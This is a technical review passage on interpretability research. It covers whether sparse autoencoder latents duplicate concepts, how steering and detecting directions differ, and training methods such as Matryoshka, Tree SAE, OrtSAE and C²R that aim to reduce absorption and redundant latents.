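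These two detecting directions were nearly orthogonal, with a cosine of just 0.11, as we would expect if they were related in the same way as v_tox and Av_tox. But the questions about real and invented entities may also differ in many unrelated ways, and each difference would give another direction that tells them apart. Galeone and colleagues conclude that a large family of directions can detect a concept, and that the cosine doesn't predict whether a behaviour can be steered.

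Correlation alone doesn't seem to explain every failure of steering. In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026), a study of medical questions, erasing the decodable information lowered the model's accuracy by 3.6 percentage points, so the model was using at least some of it. Yet the probe's confidence on a question did not correlate with the effect of steering there (r = −0.002). The study's explanation is that the signal shares most of its direction with the computation the model needs to answer correctly.

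The choice of layer can also affect whether steering works. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026), five families of factual concepts were detectable at layer 15 of Gemma-2-2B, but steering there had no effect. Steering worked at layer 22, where the concepts were aligned with the model's output. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) describes the reverse case, where adding a vector makes a model perform a task even though the relevant information can't be decoded from the residual stream with the model's output matrix.

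Vectors that detect a concept well often differ from those that steer it well, but this is weak evidence for feature multiplicity. A single matrix that turned detecting vectors into steering vectors for many unrelated concepts would be much better evidence.

### Choosing latents to steer with

The same problem arises when researchers steer with the latents of a sparse autoencoder. Galeone and colleagues found a latent that fired on 88% of the invented entities and none of the real ones, but amplifying it up to 50-fold did not make the model refuse more often.

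*SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features* (2025) gives each latent two scores. The input score is high if the latent fires on the tokens it promotes, and the output score is high if amplifying the latent makes the model produce those tokens. Latents with high output scores steered much better, while those with high input scores were relatively ineffective, even when they seemed relevant to the concept.

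Matrix binding could produce both types for one word. The induction latents are an example, since a head turns "this token is board" into "board comes next". However, any language model must map input words to output words, and it can do so without using a fixed matrix to copy a vector.

A concept may also have several latents that are useful for steering. Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, studied methods that score every latent by how differently it behaves on examples of wanted and unwanted output, and steer with the top k. In one experiment, they built sets of 100 latents by combining the top 50 with 50 drawn at random from ranks 51 to 150. Some of these sets steered better than the top 100. They also found lower-ranked latents that were close in direction to a probe for the concept, and attributed this to feature splitting.

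Liu and colleagues then replaced some of the selected latents with close neighbours of the highest-ranked ones, giving the neighbours less weight. They tested this with four scoring methods on three tasks in two models. The success rate rose in all 24 comparisons, but the median gain was only about 1.2 percentage points, and several gains were within the noise. The largest gain, from 80.8% to 85.3%, was on the task of making Llama-2-7B less toxic.

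The number of close neighbours a latent has can also affect how easily it steers the model. Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) found in *Look Before You Steer* that this number partly predicts how much a researcher has to amplify the latent to get a fixed effect, with an absolute rank correlation of up to 0.55. In Qwen3-8B, the neighbours predicted only whether a latent could steer at all.

Both studies looked for neighbours by the angle between decoder vectors. This method can find composites that share a large component, but it would not match v_tox with Av_tox, because the two are nearly orthogonal. A researcher who adds every close neighbour of a toxicity latent could therefore still leave out the most important copy.

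### Whether latents combine predictably

In *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, Ma, Mei and Sala (2026) tested whether the effects of several relevant latents add up. They used three language models and six behaviours, such as copying a word or making a verb agree with its subject. For each prompt, they took the 16 most active latents and removed different subsets of them from the activation, leaving everything else unchanged. They measured the effects of removing 384 of the 65,536 possible subsets, fitted a model to 256 of these measurements and tested it on the other 128.

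Summing the effects of individual latents ranked the unseen subsets almost correctly, with an average rank correlation of 0.978. Including a term for every pair of latents raised the average to 0.996 and improved the correlation in all 18 combinations of model and behaviour.

Predictions were much worse for steering, where the latents might not already be active. Ma and colleagues took 16 published steering latents for Llama-3.1 8B and tried 1,024 combinations on 1,400 exam questions. Adding up the latents' individual effects left 64% of the variance in Llama's response unexplained. Including pairs of latents reduced this to 39% and raised the rank correlation from 0.59 to 0.78.

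These results concern the later layers rather than multiplicity. Ma and colleagues prove that the effects add up exactly if the rest of the network is a linear function of the activation plus a constant. This is true for any set of vectors, including copies. In the toxicity example, removing v_tox changes the output by 0.9, removing Av_tox changes it by 0.1, and removing both changes it by 1.0. A network with only one vector per concept can still have effects that don't add up if its later layers are nonlinear.

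Copies could still interact in one way. If a later layer reacts fully to either v_tox or Av_tox, removing both has a large effect but removing only one has none. A pair term would capture this, but it wouldn't show that the two latents stand for the same concept, because two unrelated pieces of evidence for one answer would produce the same pattern.

Ma and colleagues also replaced the 16 contributions with random rotations that kept the same total. The individual effects of the original latents came closer to adding up in all 18 cases. For verb agreement in Mistral-7B, for example, they left about 2% of the variance unexplained, compared with 12% after rotation. The later layers were the same in both cases, so the latents are better units for predicting behaviour than arbitrary mixtures of them. But a composite or an echo feature could also be a good unit in this sense.

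Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, asked whether the set of active latents changes sensibly when a description becomes more specific. They built 200 sequences of sentences, each with up to five adjectives, such as "This is a shovel" followed by "This is a yellow shovel", and compared only the latents active on the noun. If an activation is a plain sum of features, the adjective should add some latents and leave the already active ones on.

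Adding adjectives to a noun typically switched off 20% to 60% of the noun's latents, and more adjectives switched off more of them. The trends were similar in models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Bolik and colleagues point out that an autoencoder that always uses a fixed number of latents must lose some whenever it gains others, but they also found losses in autoencoders without this limit.

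They then used the same autoencoder to look for the lost latents in earlier layers. In the middle of the network, about 60% of the lost latents had been active earlier, usually on the noun itself. About 80% of these had an input close to zero on the noun when they disappeared, which suggests that their signal had faded rather than been suppressed. So the model may have used some of this information before the layer where the autoencoder missed it.

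Absorption, in which a specific latent activates in place of a general one, could explain some of the losses, but the pattern was much the same in autoencoders designed to reduce it. Bolik and colleagues also argue that interference between latents that aren't quite orthogonal is unlikely to explain losses this large.

This experiment examines activations at one layer, so nonlinearity in later layers can't affect its result. That makes it more relevant to multiplicity, but several explanations fit the result. With outer-product binding, the vector for "shovel" depends on the word it is paired with, so a new adjective would bring in a new latent. A composite for "yellow shovel" would have the same effect. Simple matrix binding predicts fewer losses, because the noun's own vector should remain when an attention head adds a copy of "yellow".

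Some latents may disappear because they no longer apply. The word before "shovel" is "a" in one sentence and "yellow" in the other, so a latent for "the previous word is 'a'" should switch off. The loss rate counts only the latents that disappear. To test for multiplicity, a researcher would also need to check whether the latents that appear instead represent "shovel", and whether the same change of context transforms the vectors of other nouns in the same way.

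### Costs to a person reading the catalogue

Wattenberg and Viégas point out that several fine-grained versions of one feature confuse anyone trying to interpret a network. For example, the three GPT-2 latents for "the" have almost interchangeable labels, but a researcher who switched off all three to study the definite article would leave at least 29 of every 30 occurrences untouched.

A search for a general label can also fail, as it does for prepositions in Bricken and colleagues' catalogue. Someone who finds only the latent for prepositions in scientific text and uses it to count prepositions will undercount them in other texts, and may mistake the missed cases for evidence that the network doesn't recognise prepositions there.

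Experiments that remove one latent at a time carry a similar risk. In the toxicity example, removing Av_tox changes the output by 0.1, so a researcher might conclude that the network hardly uses toxicity. If a later layer needs only one of the two copies, removing either one alone would have no effect, even though the network depends on the concept.

Researchers who trace computations through a network already have to handle many similar latents by hand. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes a method from Anthropic that replaces part of each layer with a set of latents, then graphs which latents influence which others on one prompt. Ameisen and colleagues trained sets of 300,000 to 30 million latents for two language models.

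One of the prompts is "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes with "DAG". In the simplified graph, each box is a group of similar latents. Some groups are for the words in the name, others promote a word's first letter in the right place in the acronym, and one promotes "DAG" as a whole. Latents that promote D in different places may therefore belong to different groups, as we would expect if letters and positions are bound together. But the graph doesn't show whether one matrix relates the vectors of two such latents.

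The full graphs are too large to read. Around a hundred latents are active at each token, and even a short prompt can have millions of connections. Ameisen and colleagues remove the less influential parts, which typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten while losing about 20% of the behaviour the graph explains. The pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections.

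A person then inspects the texts on which each latent fires, groups latents that seem to play similar roles into "supernodes", and revises the groups by trial and error. *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (Birardi, 2025) estimates that interpreting a single prompt can take an experienced person about two hours, a figure that a post of the same name attributes to a Neuronpedia podcast. *LLMs can annotate attribution graphs* also describes the grouping as time-intensive and proposes giving the task to a language model.

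Single latents are often too narrow for a person to use, so people group them into supernodes. The need for grouping doesn't explain why the latents are too narrow, because the members of a supernode may be copies of one concept, composites that share a part, or different concepts that do the same job on a given prompt. *ADAG* (2026) notes that it is unclear what makes a good supernode because people have grouped latents manually. Latents that respond to similar inputs often push the output in opposite directions, so grouping latents only by the texts that activate them can combine latents whose effects cancel out.

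## Methods for grouping copies and recovering shared factors

People build supernodes by reading example texts and sorting latents by hand, one prompt at a time. If a network made its copies with a fixed matrix, a researcher who found that matrix could match the copies of every concept at once. Wattenberg and Viégas proposed this as a test of their conjecture. They wrote that pairing enough redundant features through a single linear transformation would be strong evidence for multiplicity and would also help organise catalogues.

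### Pairing latents through one map

Wattenberg and Viégas left the details open. For copies that come from the previous token, in a dictionary of 49,152 latents for GPT-2 small, the test could run as follows:

1. Choose about 1,000 candidate pairs by meaning, without looking at the decoder vectors. In each pair, one latent should fire on a concept and the other on the token after it.
2. Take 500 of the pairs and fit a matrix that maps the first decoder vector of each pair as closely as possible to the second.
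3. For each of the other 500 pairs, multiply the first vector by this matrix and rank the dictionary's latents by their cosine with the result, leaving out the latents used for fitting. Count how often the true partner comes first.
4. Shuffle the partners in the fitting half, fit a new matrix and count again.

Labels are a poor guide for the first step, as the three GPT-2 latents for "the" show. Timing is more useful. The latents for v and Av rarely fire on the same token, but the latent for Av should fire one token after the latent for v, so correlating activations one token apart would find such pairs. It would also pair the latents for "New" and "York", which are not copies of each other, so the later steps have to remove these false matches.

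GPT-2 small has 768 dimensions, so a matrix can fit any 500 linearly independent pairs perfectly, and only the withheld pairs count as evidence. If a rotation connects the copies without noise, 500 pairs determine what it does to 500 of the 768 dimensions. The vector predicted for a new latent would then have a cosine of about 0.81 with its true partner, compared with about 0.15 for the best of 49,152 random vectors. Even a noisy relation should therefore be easy to detect.

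The shuffling should stay within broad categories. Otherwise, a matrix that only maps animals to animals would outperform the shuffled baseline, even if it didn't map the duck to its own partner rather than the heron's. The matrix also has to outperform a constant offset, which composite latents would produce. In a separate proposal, Wattenberg and Viégas suggested running dictionary learning on synthetic vectors bound in known ways. Trying the pairing test on such data first would show how often it finds a matrix that is known to exist.

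The same procedure works for latents that vary by topic, such as those for words in scientific text and those for words in discussions of poetry. But success there would not distinguish matrix binding from outer-product binding, because a fixed context acts as a matrix in both.

McCoy and colleagues' experiment with withheld pairs resembles this test, because they predicted the vectors of nouns in positions left out of the fit. However, they used the network's activations and did not train a dictionary. Kissane and colleagues did not run this test, though their induction latents would suit it well.

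### Taking the map from an attention head

For copies that attention makes, researchers may not need to fit a matrix, because the head's weights already contain one, A = W_O W_V. They could multiply each decoder vector from a dictionary trained just before the attention layer by A, then look for the closest vector in a dictionary trained just after the layer. Since A isn't fitted to any pairs, every match counts as evidence. For the induction latents, W_V alone would be enough, because that autoencoder was trained on head outputs before W_O expands them.

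A low-rank head deletes much of what it reads, so the search should start with the latents whose vectors keep most of their length. The search also needs a higher cosine threshold for a match, because if all the copies lie in the same 64 dimensions, the best of several hundred unrelated ones can have a cosine of nearly 0.4 by chance. Matrices from other heads in the same layer would provide a control. If two heads attend to the same tokens, the researcher has to add their matrices before searching.

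Even when the vectors match, the head may not have produced the second latent's activity. If it did, the second latent should fire when the head attends to a token where the first latent fired, and weaken when the researcher removes the first latent's contribution from the head's input. A matrix fitted to pairs of latents can't be checked this way, because it doesn't identify which part of the network applies it.

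### Dictionaries with broad and narrow levels

Other methods change how the dictionary is trained so that it keeps general latents alongside specific ones. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) explains why ordinary training may not do this. It argues that a general latent and a specific one that fires only alongside it can't both be in an optimal dictionary, whatever the angle between them, unless they coincide. Splitting and absorption both avoid this conflict by making the latents mutually exclusive, so absorption is a form of splitting in which one latent stands for "none of the other subcategories". Peng and colleagues' latent for "a" returned when the limit on active latents was loosened, which suggests that the problem is sometimes milder in practice.

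Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, train several nested dictionaries at once. The first m₁ latents have to reconstruct the activation alone, then the first m₂, and so on up to the full dictionary. The loss adds up the errors:

the sum, over dictionary sizes m, of ‖x − x̂ₘ‖²

where x̂ₘ uses only the first m latents. The smallest dictionary has room only for common, general features, and its latents keep the same activations in the larger ones.

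As a result, absorption increases the total loss. In the toy data of Chanin and colleagues, a general feature v occurs alone in 20% of inputs and with a specific feature w in 5%. If the smallest dictionary has a latent for v but none for w, and that latent switches off whenever w is present, the dictionary misses v as well as w on those inputs. Its squared error rises by 1 in 5% of inputs, or 0.05 on average. With an L1 weight of 0.1, absorption reduces the L1 penalty by only about 0.003.

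*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka SAEs*, a post about the method, reports that Matryoshka autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B reconstructed activations less accurately than standard ones, but the model's predictions worsened about equally with either type. The Matryoshka autoencoders also showed much less absorption and splitting.

Martin-Linares and Ling (2026) argue in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* that redundancy and instability remain. They trained Matryoshka autoencoders in seven cycles. After each cycle, they kept the smallest group of latents that accounted for 90% of the estimated effect on next-token predictions, froze their encoder vectors, and retrained everything else. The groups from the last two cycles shared 197 latents. Because freezing carries a latent's encoder vector over to the next cycle, its survival shows that it stayed useful,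 but not that fresh training would have found it again. If the network uses both v and Av, both can survive.

Cao and colleagues build the hierarchy into the architecture of their Tree SAE. Each latent below the top level has one parent and can fire only if the parent fires. The loss sums the reconstruction errors after the first level, the first two levels and so on, which pushes parent and child to contribute to the same concept. Children that have not fired for 10 million tokens move to parents whose inputs are still poorly reconstructed.

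Cao and colleagues compared dictionaries of about 24,000 latents for GPT-2 small. The Tree SAE matched Matryoshka on splitting and absorption, and both did better than plain TopK. The Tree SAE also reconstructed activations better than the other two. Children of the same parent fired together less than 3% of the time, so they covered different cases. But the rigid structure left many latents that never fired.

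The matching pursuit autoencoder from *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) gets its levels from the encoding procedure, which picks one latent, subtracts its contribution, and then picks the next to explain what is left. In Cao and colleagues' comparison, it had the best reconstruction but did worse than TopK on both splitting and absorption, which suggests that good reconstruction is not a sign that a dictionary has found shared features.

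A tree suits the preposition latents well, with "preposition" as the parent and "in scientific text" and "in discussions of poetry" as its children. But each child has only one parent, so "the" would need its own child for scientific text. If 100 words and 100 topics combine freely, 200 latents are enough for a plain sum, whereas a tree that puts topics under words needs 100 parents and 10,000 children. Such a tree groups the variants of each word but leaves the variants of each topic spread across 100 parents.

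Hierarchies don't help group copies of a concept that differ by position. The duck on top and the duck underneath are equally specific, and either can occur without the other, so neither can be the other's parent. A shared parent would need a vector between v_duck and Av_duck, but a vector between v_duck and Av_heron would work equally well for reconstruction, so the loss doesn't favour pairing the two duck vectors.

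### Penalties on overlap

Composites such as v + w and v + u can have a cosine of 0.5 because they share v, so a penalty on similar decoder vectors should encourage the dictionary to learn v, w and u separately. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) add such a penalty in *OrtSAE* for pairs of latents with high cosine similarity. They compare latents only within blocks of the dictionary, which keeps the computation proportional to the dictionary's size. They report 9% more distinct features, 65% less absorption and 15% less composition than in a traditional autoencoder.

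*Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) penalises the squared inner products of all pairs of decoder vectors, not just the most similar pairs. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) instead makes each top-level latent's encoder vector orthogonal to the other latents' decoder vectors. The stated aim is to avoid having several latents for a concept such as "dog".

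A composite latent can contain several features and still have a low cosine similarity with each latent that shares one of them. *MetaSAEs* (2026) addresses this by training a second autoencoder on the main autoencoder's decoder vectors while the main one is still training. The training loss penalizes the main autoencoder for each vector that the second can rebuild from a few parts. This adapts Leask and colleagues' method for inspecting a finished dictionary so that it can shape the dictionary during training.

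C²R, from Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C2R*, also takes account of how strongly latents fire. For each latent i, it finds the latent j with the most similar decoder vector and adds to the loss a term proportional to

ρᵢⱼ²(‖zᵢ‖ + ‖zⱼ‖)

Here ρᵢⱼ is their cosine, or zero if the cosine is negative, and ‖zᵢ‖ is the square root of the sum of latent i's squared activations over a batch of inputs.

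Suppose a batch of 100 inputs from the toy data has 20 with v alone and 5 with both v and w. Absorption would lower the L1 penalty on this batch but raise the sum ‖zᵢ‖ + ‖zⱼ‖ from √25 + √5, or 7.24, to √20 + √10, or 7.63. The cosine factor further favors separate latents, since ρ² is zero when they are orthogonal and 0.5 for the absorbed pair.

Minimizing the sum of the norms doesn't by itself prevent mild absorption. In this example, the sum is lowest, at 7.07, when the specific latent takes over a third of the general feature. Jin and colleagues checked 4,555 pairs with absorption in trained autoencoders and found that further absorption would raise the sum in 88.1% of them.

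The comparison covered four methods on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 65,536 latents and five training runs for each method. Splitting is the average number of latents needed to detect a word's first letter. The prediction score is 1 if the reconstruction leaves the model's next-token predictions unchanged and 0 if it does no better than setting the activation to zero.

| Method | Splitting | Absorption | Average highest cosine | Prediction score |
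|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 1.10 | 0.191 | 0.333 | 0.962 |
| Matryoshka | 1.07 | 0.036 | 0.187 | 0.960 |
| OrtSAE | 1.06 | 0.082 | 0.104 | 0.962 |
| C²R | 1.04 | 0.066 | 0.099 | 0.963 |

All three alternatives clearly reduce absorption. Matryoshka's rate is about half of C²R's, with a loss of about 0.003 in the prediction score, although Jin and colleagues describe C²R as the best of the four at reducing absorption. Matryoshka's rate was also less than half of C²R's in two further comparisons that used more training text or a different collection of text. It was about 20% lower than C²R's on layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B and 15% lower on Llama-3-8B. C²R had the lowest rate only on Qwen3-8B, where even BatchTopK's was below 0.01.

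The splitting figures do little to distinguish the methods. With 26 letters, the gap between 1.10 and 1.04 comes from one or two letters needing an extra latent, and the confidence intervals overlap. On Qwen3-8B, all four methods had the same value.

A penalty that is too broad can damage the dictionary. When Jin and colleagues applied theirs to all pairs instead of nearest neighbours, absorption fell to 0.026, but the prediction score dropped to 0.944 and the average highest cosine rose to 0.57. They also acknowledge that C²R may suppress distinct features whose directions are moderately similar. Features for days of the week are clearly at risk, because they lie on a circle where neighbouring days should have similar vectors, and pushing those vectors apart would distort the circle.

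### What the cosine score misses

The average highest cosine in the table is a common measure of redundancy. It is the cosine between each latent and its nearest neighbour, averaged over the dictionary. It rises when composites share large parts, but echo features barely affect it. In the idealised case, 1,000 random feature vectors in 1,000 dimensions score about 0.10. Adding an echo copy of each doubles the size of the dictionary but raises the score only to about 0.11.

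In Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions, 65,536 random vectors would score about 0.09, so OrtSAE and C²R already score close to unrelated vectors. A dictionary with a score this low could hold one vector per concept or fifty. Absorbed features that share only a small part, such as the first letter in "short", would also barely affect the score.

Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, prove a more general version of this point. Even when the autoencoder reconstructs every activation exactly, two latents can have identical decoder vectors and never fire together, or orthogonal decoder vectors and always fire together. Orthogonal vectors can also have the same effect on the output, because later layers may map both to the same place.

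One might hope to find copies by comparing effects instead. But if the later layers are linear, a standard measure of causal similarity equals

(similarity of activations) × (cosine between the vectors' effects on the output)

Suppose v and Av each occur independently in one of every 1,000 inputs. Their activation similarity is 0.001, so their causal similarity can be no higher, even if their effects are identical. The second factor, the similarity of their effects, would be a better way to look for copies. In the toxicity example it would be 1, because both vectors push a single output in the same direction. But it would also be 1 for exclamation marks if they raised toxicity, so a high value can identify candidates for the pairing test but can't replace it.

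Suvorikova and colleagues compare two whole dictionaries with a method that can match one latent to several. Each latent has a weight equal to its share of the squared activations, and the method distributes this weight among the other dictionary's latents to minimise total dissimilarity, with a term that smooths the result. In the idealised case, three narrow latents that split a broad latent's activity 50:30:20 receive its weight in those proportions. This would suit the base64 latents, where one latent in a small dictionary corresponds to three in a larger one. The method gives no reason to group v with Av, since their activations aren't similar.

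### Supervised dictionaries

A researcher can also prevent multiplicity by fixing the list of concepts beforehand. El Harzli, Wallner and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised sparse auto-encoders for interpretable and compositional representations*, did this for the text embeddings that guide the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5. They wrote about 1,500 prompts from a list of visual attributes, such as "blond hair", "on horseback" and "coffee cup". Each attribute has a block of ten learned numbers, which is reused unchanged in every prompt that mentions the attribute and set to zero in all others. A decoder matrix turns these blocks into an embedding of about 1.3 million numbers. The method uses no encoder or sparsity penalty, because the prompt determines which blocks are active.

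To test the result, El Harzli and colleagues replaced the block for brown hair with the one for blond hair in prompts about people with blue eyes. They used scenes for which the training prompts never combined blond hair with blue eyes. They inspected more than 50 images and found the right hair colour in all of them. They note that hair colour may be an easy case and that the edits sometimes changed other parts of the image.

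The ten numbers for a concept never vary, so the decoder always turns them into the same vector. The dictionary therefore has exactly one vector per concept. If the network has several, the method finds a compromise between them, and their differences remain in the reconstruction error. The method also has the limits of a plain sum, so a prompt with a blond girl and a dark-haired boy would have the same code as one with the hair colours exchanged. Adding roles to the list would fix this, but the researcher would have to know the structure in advance, as with TPR probes.

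### Dictionaries whose latents are products

Wattenberg and Viégas hoped for a way of "factoring" features such as "preposition in scientific text" automatically. For outer-product binding, a natural design would give each concept i a short vector fᵢ and each context j a short vector cⱼ, and build the vector for the combination as

W(fᵢ ⊗ cⱼ)

with one shared matrix W. The activation of this combination would be the strength of the concept times the strength of the context.

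With 1,000 concepts, 1,000 contexts and 1,024 dimensions, an ordinary dictionary needs about a billion numbers to store a vector for each of the million pairs. With short vectors of 64 entries, the product design needs about 4.3 million, nearly all of them in W. The product design could also represent "inspiring architecture" without having seen the phrase, if it had learned both parts from other combinations.

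Such a dictionary would be harder to train and to interpret. If an activation contains several pairs, such as a wet duck and a sleeping capybara, a single product would also bind "wet" to "sleeping", so the design needs a sum of products and a way to choose how many. The parts are also not unique, because changing W can cancel the effect of multiplying every fᵢ by the same invertible matrix. Only the preference for few active concepts would favour one set of parts over another.

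The design can also represent a plain sum. If each short vector has one entry fixed at 1, the product of fᵢ and cⱼ includes a copy of each vector on its own, and W can add the two. A good fit would therefore be evidence of binding only if the dictionary predicted combinations left out of training better than one that only adds concept and context vectors.
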